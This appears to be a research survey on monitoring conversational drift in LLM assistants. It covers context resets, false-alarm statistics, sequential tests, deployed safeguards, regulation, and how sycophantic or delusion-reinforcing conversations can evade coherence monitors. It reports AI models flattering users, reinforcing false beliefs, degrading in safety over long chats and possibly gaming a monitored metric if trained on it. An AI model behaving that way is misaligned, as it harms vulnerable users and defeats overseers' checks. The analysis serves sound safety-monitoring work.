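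The method it proposes, AC3, is designed to keep what is useful. A separate model first writes a specification of the task from the user's messages alone. It then compares the assistant's work with the specification and restates the parts it judges correct. On a set of especially hard split programming problems, resetting with AC3 raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. In the customer-support test, it scored 7 to 12 percentage points below leaving the history alone, although with only three runs the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers inserted correct facts into the assistant's earlier replies, most of those facts were lost in the reset.

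These resets succeeded because they rebuilt the request, and their timing mattered little. On the split instructions, the separate model found something wrong in 94 to 99% of the turns it analysed, so the system was ready to reset at almost every opportunity.

In the same work, when the model that wrote the specification could also read the assistant's replies, accuracy on two of three tasks fell below what the system achieved with no intervention. Instructing the model to rely only on the user's requirements didn't solve the problem. A summary written by a confused model may likewise carry the confusion into a new conversation, which is a risk of the popular remedy of asking the model for a summary and starting afresh from it.

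Removing less of the conversation could be safer. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 split conversations, and the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them, though most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation allowed about six attempts, so luck explains some of the successes. In a control test on one model, replacing a reply still helped more than generating the answer again. However, the researchers identified the harmful replies by scoring the final answers, which a runtime monitor can't do.

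Compressing a conversation's history can cause losses that are harder to predict than a missing menu. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives an invented example of a user who is choosing a laptop, rejects one model and then asks, "Which is better?" A compressed history may keep the budget and the rejected laptop, but only the full conversation shows who proposed each option and how the user reacted.

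The software could guard against such losses by keeping the old conversation and continuing on a separate branch. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested branching in 30 programming scenarios with deliberately cluttered histories. Branching improved response quality by only 2.5%, but it shrank the context by 58.1%. For resets, the main advantage of branching is that the software could return to the old conversation and retrieve the menu if the woman asked about it.

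### Handing over, stopping and correcting too often

Some faults can't be corrected from inside the conversation. In Dubey's experiments, retrying a broken tool produced the same bad result. Ending the run quickly helped most, and a circuit breaker stopped looping agents after 10 steps instead of 30. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a system that acts even sooner, using a second model to check each step of the main model's reasoning as it appears and halt the reply if a step looks unsafe. A sudden halt makes more sense when the next step could do serious harm, since someone planning a lunch would probably find it more annoying than a question.

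Handing the conversation to a stronger model can itself cause drift, though it seems a gentler option. Kruthof cites work by Khraishi and colleagues (2026) in which a single switch between models was enough to do so. A person who takes over faces a similar difficulty, because they have to read the history or rely on a summary.

A controller can also do harm by correcting too strongly. Suppose a persona score is 8 units too high. If each correction removes half the error, the error shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the score overshoots to 4 too low, then 2 too high, but still settles. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the score goes to 12 too low, then 18 too high, and the error keeps growing. A user might see the assistant swing between flattery and coldness.

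Resets could also oscillate because the first answer after a reset has unusually low entropy. Suppose the average entropy of Phi-4's replies is normally 0.30 and jumps to 0.45. The rise of 0.15 exceeds the model's threshold of 0.1 and triggers a reset. The rewritten request is unusually clear, so the first new answer averages 0.15, and the next reply returns to the normal 0.30. If the software compares each reply with the one just before it, the rise is again 0.15, and an ordinary reply triggers another reset. Each reset gives the rewriting model another chance to drop a detail, much as repeated compaction removed more and more safety rules.

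Slow signals can make the system correct for too long. A score averaged over the last 20 turns would stay low for some time after a successful correction, so a controller that didn't allow for this delay would keep correcting a conversation that had already recovered.

Simple limits reduce these risks. AC3's default version waits until the third user message in most tests and allows at most three resets per conversation. A system could also ignore the signal for a few turns after each correction, or try a reminder first and reset only if the reminder fails. The conversational experiments with reminders, warnings and resets each used only one kind of correction, so they don't show whether starting with a milder correction and escalating would work better.

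## When should an alarm sound, and how many false alarms follow?

Capping resets limits the harm that false alarms do, but it doesn't make them rarer. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of healthy turns, about 39% of healthy 50-turn conversations will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To bring that share down to 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one healthy turn in a thousand. These figures assume that a false alarm on one turn doesn't make another more likely. If false alarms cluster, they affect fewer conversations, but each of those gets several.

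The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common drift is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations drift, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the healthy ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. Catching every drifting conversation would raise that share to only 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. At 15%, automatic correction could easily do more harm than good, since even the most tolerant of Theron's models needed about 20% of alarms to be right.

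### A detection rate without a control

The largest test of the Information Digital Twin's alarm used simulated running robots instead of conversations. Hafez and colleagues exposed each of 21 trained controllers to eight disturbances, such as 10% stronger gravity, a push to the torso, or noise in the robot's movements or observations. Each of the 168 trials had 50 episodes, and the disturbance began in episode 15.

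The twin calculated P, forward uncertainty, backward uncertainty and the difference between the two over windows of 300 steps, with a new window starting every 50 steps. Each measure's mean and standard deviation came from the first 14 episodes. The alarm sounded when any of the four measures was more than three standard deviations from its mean. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rule to the reward, the score that the controllers had learned to maximise.

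| Signal | Disturbances detected (%) | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four measures | 89.3 | 42 |
| P alone | 73.2 | 74 |
| Forward uncertainty alone | 70.8 | 69 |
| Backward uncertainty alone | 69.6 | 75 |
| Difference alone | 69.0 | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0 | 184 |

A single reading beyond the limit, at any time in the remaining 36 episodes, counted as a detection, so a false alarm could occur at many points. There were about 710 windows after the disturbance began, but neighbouring windows share 250 of their 300 steps, so they amount to some 118 separate ones. A normally distributed reading falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. If the readings were normal and independent, one measure would raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.9973¹¹⁸, or 27%, of runs with no disturbance. With four independent measures, the figure would be 72%.

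The four measures are not independent, because one is the difference between two of the others. If they always crossed their limits together, the rate would fall back to 27%. But the overlapping windows add some chances of a false alarm, and real readings often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. The estimate is rough, but large enough to change how the 89.3% should be read.

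Combining the measures raised detection from 73.2% of disturbances with P alone to 89.3%, so the other three measures caught 60% of the disturbances that P missed. Hafez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the measures complement each other. But three independent measures would raise a false alarm in 62% of undisturbed runs, so chance could account for the whole gain.

The delays are better evidence, because half of the detections came within 42 windows. That span covers only about seven non-overlapping windows, and by the same calculation the four-measure rule would raise a false alarm within it in about 7% of undisturbed runs, so many of those detections were probably real. Comparing P alone with the reward is also fairer, since each has one chance per window to raise an alarm, and P still detected far more disturbances, and sooner. The twin probably outperforms the reward as a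 warning signal, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how often each raises an alarm when nothing is wrong.

Hafez and colleagues did not report that control, and they acknowledge that they did no "dedicated false-positive analysis on held-out unperturbed data". They suggest that the 14 baseline episodes give an implicit estimate of stability, but they used those episodes to set the limits, so the same episodes can't also test them. As a first check, they could set the limits on episodes 1 to 7 and count the alarms in episodes 8 to 14.

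In the companion paper on agency, Hafez and colleagues say they left five of the 21 controllers out of the detection analysis because their rewards varied too much before the disturbance. Those controllers are the most likely to cause false alarms. Yet the same paper reports results for 168 trials and 21 controllers, which would include these five.

A wider limit would reduce false alarms. With four independent measures, a limit of about 3.9 standard deviations would keep the chance of any false alarm in a run to 5%. But this figure depends on the shape of the distribution far from its mean, and the baseline contained only about 46 separate windows, too few to show that shape.

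### One threshold for the whole conversation

A simpler method is to set the threshold from complete conversations, without assuming any distribution. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using signals that fall when something goes wrong. The alarm sounds the first time the signal drops below a threshold λ. The researchers define a false alarm as any alarm during a conversation where nothing goes wrong, however many turns it has.

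Suppose a company has 99 conversations that people have checked and found sound. A program runs the monitor on each and records the lowest score it reached. If a given threshold would flag k of the n conversations, the rule is to choose the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false-alarm rate the company will accept. For ε = 5% and n = 99, k can be at most 4, so the threshold goes at the fifth-lowest of the recorded scores. With fewer than 19 conversations, no threshold satisfies the rule, because even k = 0 gives more than 5%.

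Taking the lowest score from each conversation accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm, because that score already reflects every turn and any dependence between turns. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration conversations, so one unlucky set could still give a threshold that is too high. A stricter version limits that risk to a chosen probability but misses more failures.

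Schirmer and colleagues first tried the method on mathematics problems, using a separate model trained to score each step of a solution. The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits, and the simple threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through on average. They then tested it on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, using the safety classifier Llama Guard as the signal. False alarms again stayed within the limits, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. It caught nearly all of them in another collection, where the classifier had been trained for that exact task. Calibration controls the false-alarm rate but can't make up for information missing from the signal.

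That limitation matters especially for self-monitoring. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the generating model's own token probabilities, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a permitted false-alarm rate of around 30%. A signal unrelated to correctness would detect about 30% at that setting, so the model's probabilities carried some information, but not much.

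Even if a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct when the model makes fewer errors. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. If a monitor caught 90% of wrong answers and flagged 5% of right ones, 67% of its alarms would be correct for Haiku and 98% for Mistral.

The method can instead set a limit on missed failures and choose the lowest threshold that meets it, however many false alarms result. A developer would have to decide which error matters more.

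### Letting evidence build up

A threshold on single readings misses a series of slightly poor ones. One common way to combine readings is to average the most recent ones and repeat a significance test after each new reading. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on scores from an LLM judge, using a test with a nominal error rate of 5%. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. The 5% rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance, not to one repeated until it gives a positive result.

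Sequential tests allow for continuous checking. The evidence starts at 1, and after each turn a program multiplies it by

probability of this reading if the conversation is failing / probability of this reading if it is healthy.

Suppose a signal is low on 10% of turns in healthy conversations and 40% of turns in failing ones. A low reading multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and any other reading multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. In a healthy conversation, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

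The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes all of it on each fair bet. The chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. If a developer will accept a false-alarm rate of α, the alarm is set to sound when the evidence reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens in a healthy conversation is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm sounds at 20. Two low readings in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 16, and a third raises it to 64, which triggers the alarm.

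Late drift takes longer to detect. In the example, the evidence reaches the threshold of 20 after about ten turns if the conversation is failing from the start. If the first 20 turns are healthy, the evidence typically falls to about 0.01 and then needs about 24 failing turns to reach the threshold. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines the product so that it can start at any chosen time, which would avoid this delay. But if a monitor starts a new product at every turn, each product adds another chance of a false alarm, so the monitor has to divide the permitted 5% among them.

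Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, applied a sequential test to a different kind of coherence, the consistency of a model's probabilities for related events. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. With α set at 0.0001, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 10,000. The test flagged Llama 3.3 70B after 16 groups of questions, GPT-5.4-nano after 177 and GPT-5.4-mini after 422. It did not flag Claude Haiku 4.5 in 603 groups.

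Haiku's forecasts may still have been inconsistent, because the test makes a cautious allowance for random variation between samples, and Haiku's inconsistencies were on average smaller than that allowance. The other results show how long a sequential test can take when a fault is small and the threshold is strict, and few conversations last 422 turns.

The guarantee also depends on knowing both probabilities in the ratio. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio for agents that work in steps, using earlier runs with known outcomes. After each step, a classifier estimates the chance g that the run will succeed, given the scores so far. If a share π of earlier runs succeeded, the evidence is

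(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

If 80% of earlier runs succeeded and the current run's chance of success has dropped to 20%, the evidence is 4 × 4 = 16, just short of the threshold for α = 5%.

Errors in the classifier can break the guarantee. When Schirmer and colleagues tested this method with the 1/α threshold, its false-alarm rate for Mistral exceeded the permitted limit when that limit was set to 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues offer a safer version that records the highest evidence value in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from those values. It needs at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%.

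Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives they tested, across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, stopping failing runs early preserved up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. In Schirmer and colleagues' comparison, the simple threshold caught failures earlier, but the sequential method sometimes caught more of them. A developer who wants to interrupt a faulty answer quickly may therefore do better with the simple threshold.

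### Does trouble show in advance?

An alarm would be more useful if it sounded before the first bad reply. Pendyala argues in *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers* that failures often follow a detectable period of instability. The paper's main dataset has 553 public conversations (3,242 turns) with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply as acceptable or as one of nine kinds of failure, and people who checked random samples agreed with 96% of the labels.

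The warning signal comes from a simple text classifier that estimates how many of seven standards, such as relevance, consistency and completeness, a reply fails to meet. A program compares the latest few turns with a longer stretch of about ten and sorts each turn into a low, middle or high risk state. A failure followed within three turns after 38% of low-risk turns and 89% of high-risk turns.

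These percentages partly reflect how common failures were. Gemini labelled 45.7% of all turns as failures. Even among turns with no move to a riskier state, 70% were followed by a failure within three turns, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have been right about 70% of the time.

The contrast was also much weaker in data that Pendyala had set aside for testing. Where the risk in the high state was significantly greater, it was about 1.2 to 1.7 times the risk in the low state, compared with 2.3 times in the main result. If failures were rare and the risk in the low state was 1%, a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to only 1.5% in the high state.

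Pendyala also reports that the risk states persist for several turns, and treats this as evidence of unstable phases. But neighbouring readings share most of their turns, so even random scores would produce states that persist. Conversations in the main dataset average only six turns, so the ten-turn stretch often covers the whole conversation so far. Some forecasts for the held-out data extend 20 turns ahead, although those conversations average only seven or eight turns.

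A comparison within conversations is more relevant to early warning. Pendyala compared the five turns before each failure with the five turns before those. Instability was higher in the later five, by more than random reordering of the turns would explain. However, the later five could include earlier failures, so the signal may have reflected trouble that had already begun. Instability would also rise if replies generally got worse as conversations went on, whether or not a failure was near.

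The preprint therefore gives reasonable evidence that failures cluster, but not that a warning comes before the first one. A stronger test would use only the first failure in each conversation, require several acceptable replies before it, and compare it with the same turn in conversations that stayed sound. In Kruthof's drifting runs, the first sign of trouble usually came by the second turn, which would leave almost no time for a warning.

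### When normal changes

All these methods compare current behaviour with a record of normal behaviour. Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee requires calibration conversations similar to those the monitor will be used on. A threshold set using conversations about meal planning could fail for people debugging software, who may change direction more often and write longer messages. Length alone also matters, because a 50-turn conversation has more chances to cross the threshold than the ten-turn conversations a company might have used to set it.

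A separate baseline for each conversation isn't affected by differences between users and topics, but a few turns are too few to estimate it well. Suppose a monitor sets a three-standard-deviation limit from a conversation's opening turns, and the readings are normal and independent. With five opening turns, it would wrongly flag about 5% of later healthy turns on average, compared with 0.27% if the limit used the true mean and standard deviation. With ten turns the figure is 2%, and with 30 it is 0.6%. The opening turns can also contain the fault. The first five turns of the retirement lunch conversation include the ham terrine and the shopping list for six.

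Normal behaviour can also change within a healthy conversation. Someone planning a lunch may start with open questions and finish with brief requests for quantities, which would shift many of the signals without a loss of coherence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests looking for a change in how each reading depends on earlier ones, instead of a change in the average. That would allow for such patterns, but a monitor would need more data to learn them.

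Keeping a separate baseline for each topic can reveal faults that an overall average hides. Li simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one with separate records for each topic did. But every extra record adds another chance of a false alarm. Five quality scores and four topics make 20 records, so the evidence in any one of them has to reach 400 instead of 20 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

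A software update can move the baseline without any change in the conversations. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who didn't know about the change might have concluded that the product had improved. A stricter judge would lower scores and could trigger alarms about a healthy system.

Li's remedy is a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals, and a sequential test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Since the items never change, only a change in the judge can shift that gap. If this test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set period afterwards, the system attributes the change to the judge. It correctly identified the change of judge in all 60 runs, and a stricter scoring prompt in 110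 of 120.

A coherence monitor could use the same idea by keeping a fixed set of labelled conversations and recalculating its signal on them after every update. This would reveal changes in the model that computes the signal, but not changes in the users or their topics. To detect those, someone would have to label recent conversations from time to time.

Readings after a correction may also differ from those in the conversations used to set the threshold, so a false-alarm rate measured on uninterrupted conversations applies only up to the first correction. A system that is expected to make several corrections would need to be calibrated on conversations that include them.

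## What do deployed assistants monitor, and what would a coherence signal miss?

Companies already run automated monitors on live conversations, at a far larger scale than any of these experiments. The monitors they have described publicly respond to harm, abuse or session length, and none responds directly to lost coherence.

Drift is part of the reason deployed assistants have monitors. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI thought that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. It gave no figures for how often this happened or how long it took.

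### Safeguards in ChatGPT and Claude

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What follows | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's output classifiers | A reply that goes against safety training | The software blocks the reply | Harm |
| ChatGPT's break reminders | A very long session | A suggestion to take a break | Time |
| ChatGPT's human review | Signs that a user plans to harm others | Reviewers may ban the account or contact the police | Harm |
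| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Earlier signs of serious risk | The model treats related requests more carefully | Harm |
| Claude's option to end a chat | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | The user can't continue that chat | Abuse |

The summaries are the newest of these. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a seemingly harmless request may mean something different after signs of distress, even if they appeared in an earlier conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning therefore writes short factual notes about those signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. This is a sensible way to address the losses that ordinary compaction causes, because the notes preserve the facts that most need to be kept.

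In OpenAI's tests on long conversations, the May 2026 updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so the 50% rise could be from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could make an innocent request look suspicious. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, but needless caution in one conversation in a thousand would hardly affect an average preference.

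Claude's option to end a chat comes closer to self-monitoring, because the model's own judgement leads directly to an action. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents it mainly as part of the company's work on the possible welfare of AI systems. Claude may end a chat only when several attempts at redirection have failed or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk. The user can still start a new chat or edit an earlier message to continue on a new branch. A friendly user with growing delusions would not trigger this safeguard.

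### What regulators ask for

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to catalogue what practitioners find hard about monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, and it imposes no requirements.

Several of its entries apply directly to coherence signals. Practitioners lacked agreed baselines and wanted thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. Labels for live conversations often arrive late, are expensive or never exist. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute because most users ignore them and unhappy users are more likely to respond. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the measurement of drift. The same problem arises when calibrating a monitor after its own corrections.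 Others asked how to monitor sycophancy. Questions about how people and systems interact made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

The law is more specific, but about a narrower set of harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which requires some check during use. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

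From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This count doesn't show the monitor's detection rate or false-alarm rate. An operator that made 10,000 referrals could have a very sensitive monitor, a monitor that raises many false alarms, or many users in distress.

A second law, SB 1119, will replace the provisions for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Its new duties include risk assessments and independent audits (legislative digest, CalMatters, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most duties start that July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Eichen and Leong expect its definition, shared with SB 243, to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

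According to Eichen and Leong, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, simplified this duty, reporting that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

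Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* criticises the New York law and SB 243 for covering only explicit expressions, because distress may emerge indirectly over many messages. As these sources describe them, none of the three laws requires an operator to measure coherence.

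### Distress spread over 21 turns

The same study tested six models in June and July 2026 to see what happens when distress does emerge indirectly. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and makes five worrying remarks in passing. The remarks either all appeared in the message at turn 21 or were spread over turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

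Two of the support workers set the response they expected in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. An LLM judge then classified the reply at turn 21. Across more than 7,400 conversations, including controls without worrying remarks, the six models produced these results, in per cent:

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
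|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 99 |

Spreading out the remarks made almost no difference to what the support workers expected. They wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios, so GPT-5.5 met the standard in only 3% of conversations even though it suggested support in 71%. Grok's replies did not address the distress at all in 57% of conversations with scattered remarks, compared with 1% when the remarks appeared together.

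The researchers checked 30 complete conversations, and all stayed coherent apart from mild inconsistencies. Given the failure rates in the table, several presumably ended with an inadequate reply, but even a perfect coherence monitor would have passed all 30.

These figures describe the models, not the finished products, because the researchers tested them without standing instructions, extended reasoning, or the companies' classifiers and memory. That may partly explain why GPT-5.5 did so badly soon after OpenAI had reported large gains. OpenAI's tests also concentrated on acute danger, whereas each remark in the study was meant to fall short of a crisis. The study's standard sets only a minimum strength for the reply, so a model that put safety first in every conversation, including those on everyday topics, would score 100%.

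The conversations would be a poor test of conditional contribution, because the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so no reply could affect what the user said next. But they do show that an assistant can fail the user while its text remains coherent.

### When user and model agree too much

A worse case for coherence signals is a conversation in which user and model reinforce each other's false beliefs. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. In August 2025, ChatGPT might have explored the idea with curiosity and subtly reinforced it. Each message follows naturally from the last, so embedding similarity would probably be high, and an LLM judge that rated only relevance would not flag a problem.

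Conditional contribution (ε) can be highest for an inconsistent model and equal for the most harmful and most careful models. Suppose half of a model's replies encourage the belief and half question it. The user's next message develops the belief nine times in ten after encouragement and one time in ten after a question. If the user's previous message makes no difference, knowing the reply reduces the uncertainty about the next message from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so ε is 0.53. A model that always encouraged the belief would have an ε of zero if all its replies fell into one group, and so would a model that always questioned it.

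There is good evidence that models agree too readily. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, in which those who used a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

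There is less evidence on delusions. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model makes their condition worse. Lawsuits allege that assistants reinforced delusions, and some users have told interviewers that validating answers strengthened their existing views. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%.

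None of this research measured coupling, so the prediction that such conversations would look healthy is based mainly on how the measures work. Goodall and colleagues found that poor therapists had more influence on their clients' next words, which gives the prediction some support. Activations may be more useful here, since Lu and colleagues' persona readings fell in conversations with distressed users.

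Harm can be easier to detect than lost coherence. According to a press release from the California State Senate, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine, six times as often as he did. A program that counted a single word could have found that pattern. A coherence signal might have missed it, because the conversations could have kept their structure throughout, unlike those in Hafez and colleagues' "silent uncoupling", where the replies are good but the conversation has lost its structure.

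### When a weak link is a good sign

Coupling can also fall because a user does something sensible, such as correcting a mistake. If the woman planning the retirement lunch had noticed the ham and written "No, one guest doesn't eat meat", the conversation would have started to recover at that message. But a measure of similarity or predictability might have dropped there, after staying high through the turns that contained the mistakes.

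Two of the three scripted disruptions in Hafez and colleagues' dialogue experiment were contradictions and changes of topic, which real users produce whenever they correct a model or move on to something else. Reliably flagging such messages would be a drawback in a monitor meant to detect lost coherence. If one healthy turn in 20 opened a new subject and the monitor flagged them all, its false-alarm rate would be at least 5%.

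Monitors that compare replies with established facts face a different difficulty when the user revises one of those facts. Suppose the woman writes that six guests have cancelled. A shopping list for six is now correct, and a monitor that still held the number twelve would flag it. The map of claims from He and colleagues allows for revision, but the program has to detect that the user has revised something. It can easily update the count from "Six of them can't come", whereas "My sister's lot are out" also requires the number of people in the sister's group.

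A monitor would need to determine who caused a break in coherence and whether they meant to. Rao and colleagues list user intent as a gap in current practice, citing the developers of Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio, who say it can't determine definitively why someone made a request. A system could ask users whether they meant to change the subject, but asking every time would soon become tiresome. It could instead treat breaks that begin with the user as normal, and raise an alarm only if the model's next reply fails to follow the change. Testing this rule on real conversations with labelled topic changes would show how many false alarms it avoids and whether it misses users who have become confused themselves.

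### Training a model to keep the signal high

Developers who have a numerical measure of coherence may be tempted to train the model to raise it. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge for monitoring. In its usual form, the law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The formulas suggest how each coherence signal might break down, but these are predictions, not experimental results.

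Bi-predictability (P), as Hafez and colleagues calculated it for text, is roughly the next prompt's share of the total entropy. The model can raise that share by making its replies less varied. With the entropies guessed earlier, cutting the reply's entropy from 6 bits to 3, the entropy of eight equally common words, raises P from 0.29 to 0.34. Training for a higher P could therefore produce a model that answers in a handful of words.

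The model could raise conditional contribution by ending its replies with leading questions. "Would you like a starter or a pudding?" makes the next message much easier to predict from the reply, whether or not the user wanted either. A similarity score would reward repeating the user's words and staying on the user's chosen subject, which comes close to training for sycophancy. Such a score might also suit a company that wanted to keep people talking, given how the sycophantic assistant affected the 1,364 adults.

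The signal could lose its value even without any training. If the software drafts five replies and sends the one with the highest score, it would favour replies with whatever features raise the score, including replies that score highly only because of errors in the scoring. The score would then no longer be an independent check on the reply sent.

Developers could keep one signal out of training and use it only for monitoring, though they would also have to avoid using its readings to choose between model versions. Probes have an advantage over a fixed formula such as P because they can be refitted. In the earlier experiment on training against a probe, a newly fitted probe still worked almost as well as before.

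### What the monitor has to remember

A table of token counts needs less storage than a transcript, but it could still contain the name of a medicine or an employer, which is sometimes enough to identify someone. The group numbers that Hafez and colleagues used for conditional contribution reveal much less, because a turn might appear only as "prompt group 2, reply group 1". A program could calculate these numbers and then delete the text.

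Testing such a monitor is harder to do privately. Someone has to read conversations to decide which ones failed, and Schirmer and colleagues' method needs dozens of sound conversations to set a strict threshold. Closure requires records of the text on both sides of every handover. Hafez and colleagues withheld their human-model conversations, which protected the person who had them but prevented outside checks.

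Rao and colleagues describe this conflict as a barrier to monitoring in general. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names doesn't always protect users, because the times and details of a system's activity can still identify them. The risk grows as people discuss more sensitive matters with these systems, for example in therapy apps.

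A false alarm can also expose a private conversation to a stranger. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers can dismiss a flagged case as low risk, users can appeal against enforcement decisions, and the company refers some cases to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a monitor for those signs wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, reviewers would receive conversations from nearly 10,000 more people in every million.

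Rules that protect children's privacy can also conflict with monitoring. Eichen and Leong explain that Adam's Law requires operators to turn off persistent conversational memory for children by default. But a system that tracks risk across conversations has to store some information from them. The law also requires operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to everyone. Where an app store or operating system can't supply the age, California's proposed regulations would allow facial analysis or government identification, so a company may have to collect more personal data to find out which users are children.

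### Combining structure and meaning

Coherence signals can be combined with other checks. A structural measure could detect broken handovers and repetition, while a semantic check, which considers meaning, could look for harm and false beliefs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging both kinds of signal for security, but does not test whether the combination detects lost coherence.

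How the checks are combined matters a great deal. Suppose a harm monitor detects 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A coupling monitor flags 10% of both, because coupling has no connection with harm in this example. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the results are:

| Design | Harmful conversations detected (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
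| Harm monitor alone | 80 | 2 |
| Alarm if either monitor triggers | 82 | 12 |
| Harm monitor runs only after a coupling alarm | 8 | 0.2 |

Hafez and colleagues suggest running an LLM judge only when P changes, which has the same structure as the last row. This saves computation, but the judge would never run on a delusional conversation that stayed tightly coupled. To catch those, the semantic check would have to run on every conversation, or at least on a random sample of those with normal readings.

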